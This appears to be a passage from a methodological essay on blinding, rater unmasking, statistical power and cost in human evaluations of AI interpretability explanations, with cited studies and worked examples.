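One could skip the label experiment and instead correct the result using the study's own guesses. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the outcomes into four groups by treatment and guess, then resampling so that exactly half of the guesses are right, as in a perfectly blinded trial. In simulated trials of a useless drug whose users expected it to work, an ordinary analysis found a benefit 78% of the time and the corrected one only 3%. In a real trial of tiny doses of psychedelics, the correction reduced the effect on people's energy by about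 40%, and four other apparent benefits were no longer statistically significant.

In those simulations, however, the guess always influenced the outcome and never the reverse. If raters guess from their own ratings, the correction removes real differences in quality. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (2023) describes another problem for vaccines, where something unmeasured may affect both the outcome and the side effect that reveals the treatment. Similarly, a confusing transcript could make the new method's explanation recognisable and also lower its rating. Comparing recognised explanations with unrecognised ones would then partly compare confusing transcripts with clear ones. The label experiment avoids both problems because it randomises what each rater believes.

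Even if every assumption holds, 60 ratings per arm leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.15 to 0.45, so the bias could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.36. Including the uncertainty in the label effect widens the range for the bias to roughly 0.07 to 0.41.

These intervals treat the 120 guesses as independent, but the guesses come from six people. In the example where two raters recognise nearly everything, an interval that treats the six raters as the sample runs from −0.19 to 0.79. With an interval that wide, we can infer almost nothing from the study about how well other reviewers would be blinded.

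The ratings are even noisier. Their standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the interval for the difference of 0.5 is −0.04 to 1.04 before any correction. Even with blinding, detecting a true difference of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 140 ratings per method, and detecting 0.26 would take about 520.

### Audits that would miss a rater who knows

Researchers sometimes check their raters carefully without checking whether the raters were blind. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an AI system that proposes new crystals, one guided by experts' preferences and one not. A rater looked at pairs of diagrams showing the energies that electrons can have in each crystal, and chose the one with the flatter band. The rater was one of the paper's authors but did not know which version had produced which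 crystal. The guided version won 65% of the pairs in the main comparison, excluding ties.

Much of this study was exemplary. The researchers registered their plans in advance, randomised which side of the screen each item appeared on, secretly repeated some pairs, and did not look at the results until all the votes were in. They also report "blinding audits", which the study passed.

| Audit | Reported result | Result if the rater had recognised the guided version and favoured it in close calls |
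|---|---|---|
| Do choices drift over time? | No detectable drift | No drift |
| Does the rater decide repeated pairs the same way? | Yes, 47 out of 47 times | Yes |
| Does the rater prefer one side of the screen? | No detectable preference | No preference |
| How often does the rater declare a tie? | 27% to 33% of pairs | Perhaps less often, but nobody knows the normal rate |

These audits check consistency, so they would catch a rater who was tired, careless or biased toward the left-hand side. A rater who knew the source would pass them easily, and might even be more consistent than one who didn't. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a fixed formula that scores flatness also picked the guided version in 57% of the same pairs. But the audits cannot show whether the extra 8 percentage points come from expertise or from recognizing the source.

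To test for unmasking, the rater would guess which version in each pair was the guided one. These guesses would be hard to interpret in this study because the guided version was supposed to produce flatter bands, so a rater could often be right by picking the flatter one. The 98 pairs that the rater called ties in the main comparison would be more informative. If the rater correctly identified the guided version in, say, 65 of them, something other than flatness must have revealed it.

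### Objections to the protocol

Experts are scarce. Feng and colleagues had 12,000 physicians emailed to find raters for their comparison of medical AI tools, and 149 completed the evaluation. This protocol needs three separate groups of people who know the field, one each for the panel, the ratings and the label experiment. A specialised area of interpretability research may not have enough such people, and those it has may have worked on one of the methods. The organisers could use less specialised reviewers for the label experiment, but the label effect may be smaller for them than for specialists.

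When raters are scarce, organisers have a reason to ask more of each one. In the study of ten chatbots by Aledhari and colleagues, each participant rated 620 answers, which took about 60 hours. The researchers varied the order so that tiredness would affect every chatbot's ratings equally, but raters could still learn each chatbot's style. Limiting each person to 30 items reduces this problem but requires more raters.

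Style normalisation may remove what makes a method good. If the new method's main advantage is that reviewers can read its explanations in 20 seconds, expanding them to 120 words removes that advantage. Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between "tool blinding" and "preservation of customized features". The organisers could have another group rate the original texts. If the new method led by 0.9 points there instead of 0.5, the extra 0.4 could come from brevity or from raters recognising the method, and only a task that measures speed or accuracy would separate the two.

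Guess questions can make raters suspicious. Asking them at the end protects the current study, but in a small field the same people will rate the next study and look for cues from the start. Bang warns that collecting more data about blinding "may do more harm than good" and prefers thorough testing before the trial. When most raters have taken part in such a study before, it may be better to rely on the panel and ask only a few raters the guess question.

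The protocol is also expensive.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of the panel test | 400 guesses, 2 minutes each | 13 |
| Checking the rewritten explanations | 120 texts, 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Ratings, including placebos | 180 ratings, 10 minutes each | 30 |
| Guesses | 180 guesses, 1 minute each | 3 |
| Label experiment | 226 ratings, 10 minutes each | 38 |
| Total | | 94 |

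Just collecting 120 ratings from the six reviewers would take 20 hours. The label experiment alone takes longer than the ratings it helps to interpret. Organisers who don't have time for it could use the label effect from a similar study and report the bias for a range of values, such as 0.4 to 1.2 points. Renaming files, separating the jobs, asking for guesses and publishing them take the least time, so organisers have little excuse for leaving those steps out.

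In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared standards in interpretability research, including tests on random models, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Evaluators could follow every step here and still study a question that doesn't matter, such as whether reviewers like an explanation that never changes their decision.

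### When to ask for an answer instead of an opinion

Suppose the organisers use transcripts in which investigators have already established whether the agent did anything harmful. Reviewers read the transcript and an explanation, then decide whether the flag was right. If they are right 70% of the time with the old method and 80% with the new one, the organisers need about 290 decisions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10 minutes each, the 580 decisions take about 97 hours, almost the same as the 94 hours for the full protocol. This design also measures how well the explanations help reviewers judge flags, which is their purpose, and it needs no label experiment.

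Beliefs about the source have less influence on such tasks. In an experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people read a description of a chatbot and then used it for three tasks. Afterwards, the description still affected their opinion of the chatbot, but the quality of their work depended on which chatbot they really had, not on the description. Hiding the source is still worthwhile because the descriptions changed how people worked. In one task, people who expected a strong model copied more of its wording.

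A task with a known answer is better than ratings whenever the organisers can build one that resembles real use. This is especially true when they expect a small difference between the methods, when the methods are easy to recognise, or when the only raters they can recruit have a stake in the result. Ratings are still needed for qualities that have no right answer, such as whether an explanation is clear. They are also useful when the only known answers are planted flaws that may differ from natural ones.

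The two approaches can share the same reviewers. If the organisers choose flags that investigators have already settled, each reviewer can give a verdict on the flag before rating the explanation. If a method scores higher on ratings but not on verdicts, its advantage probably comes from style, unmasking, or a quality that does not help reviewers decide.
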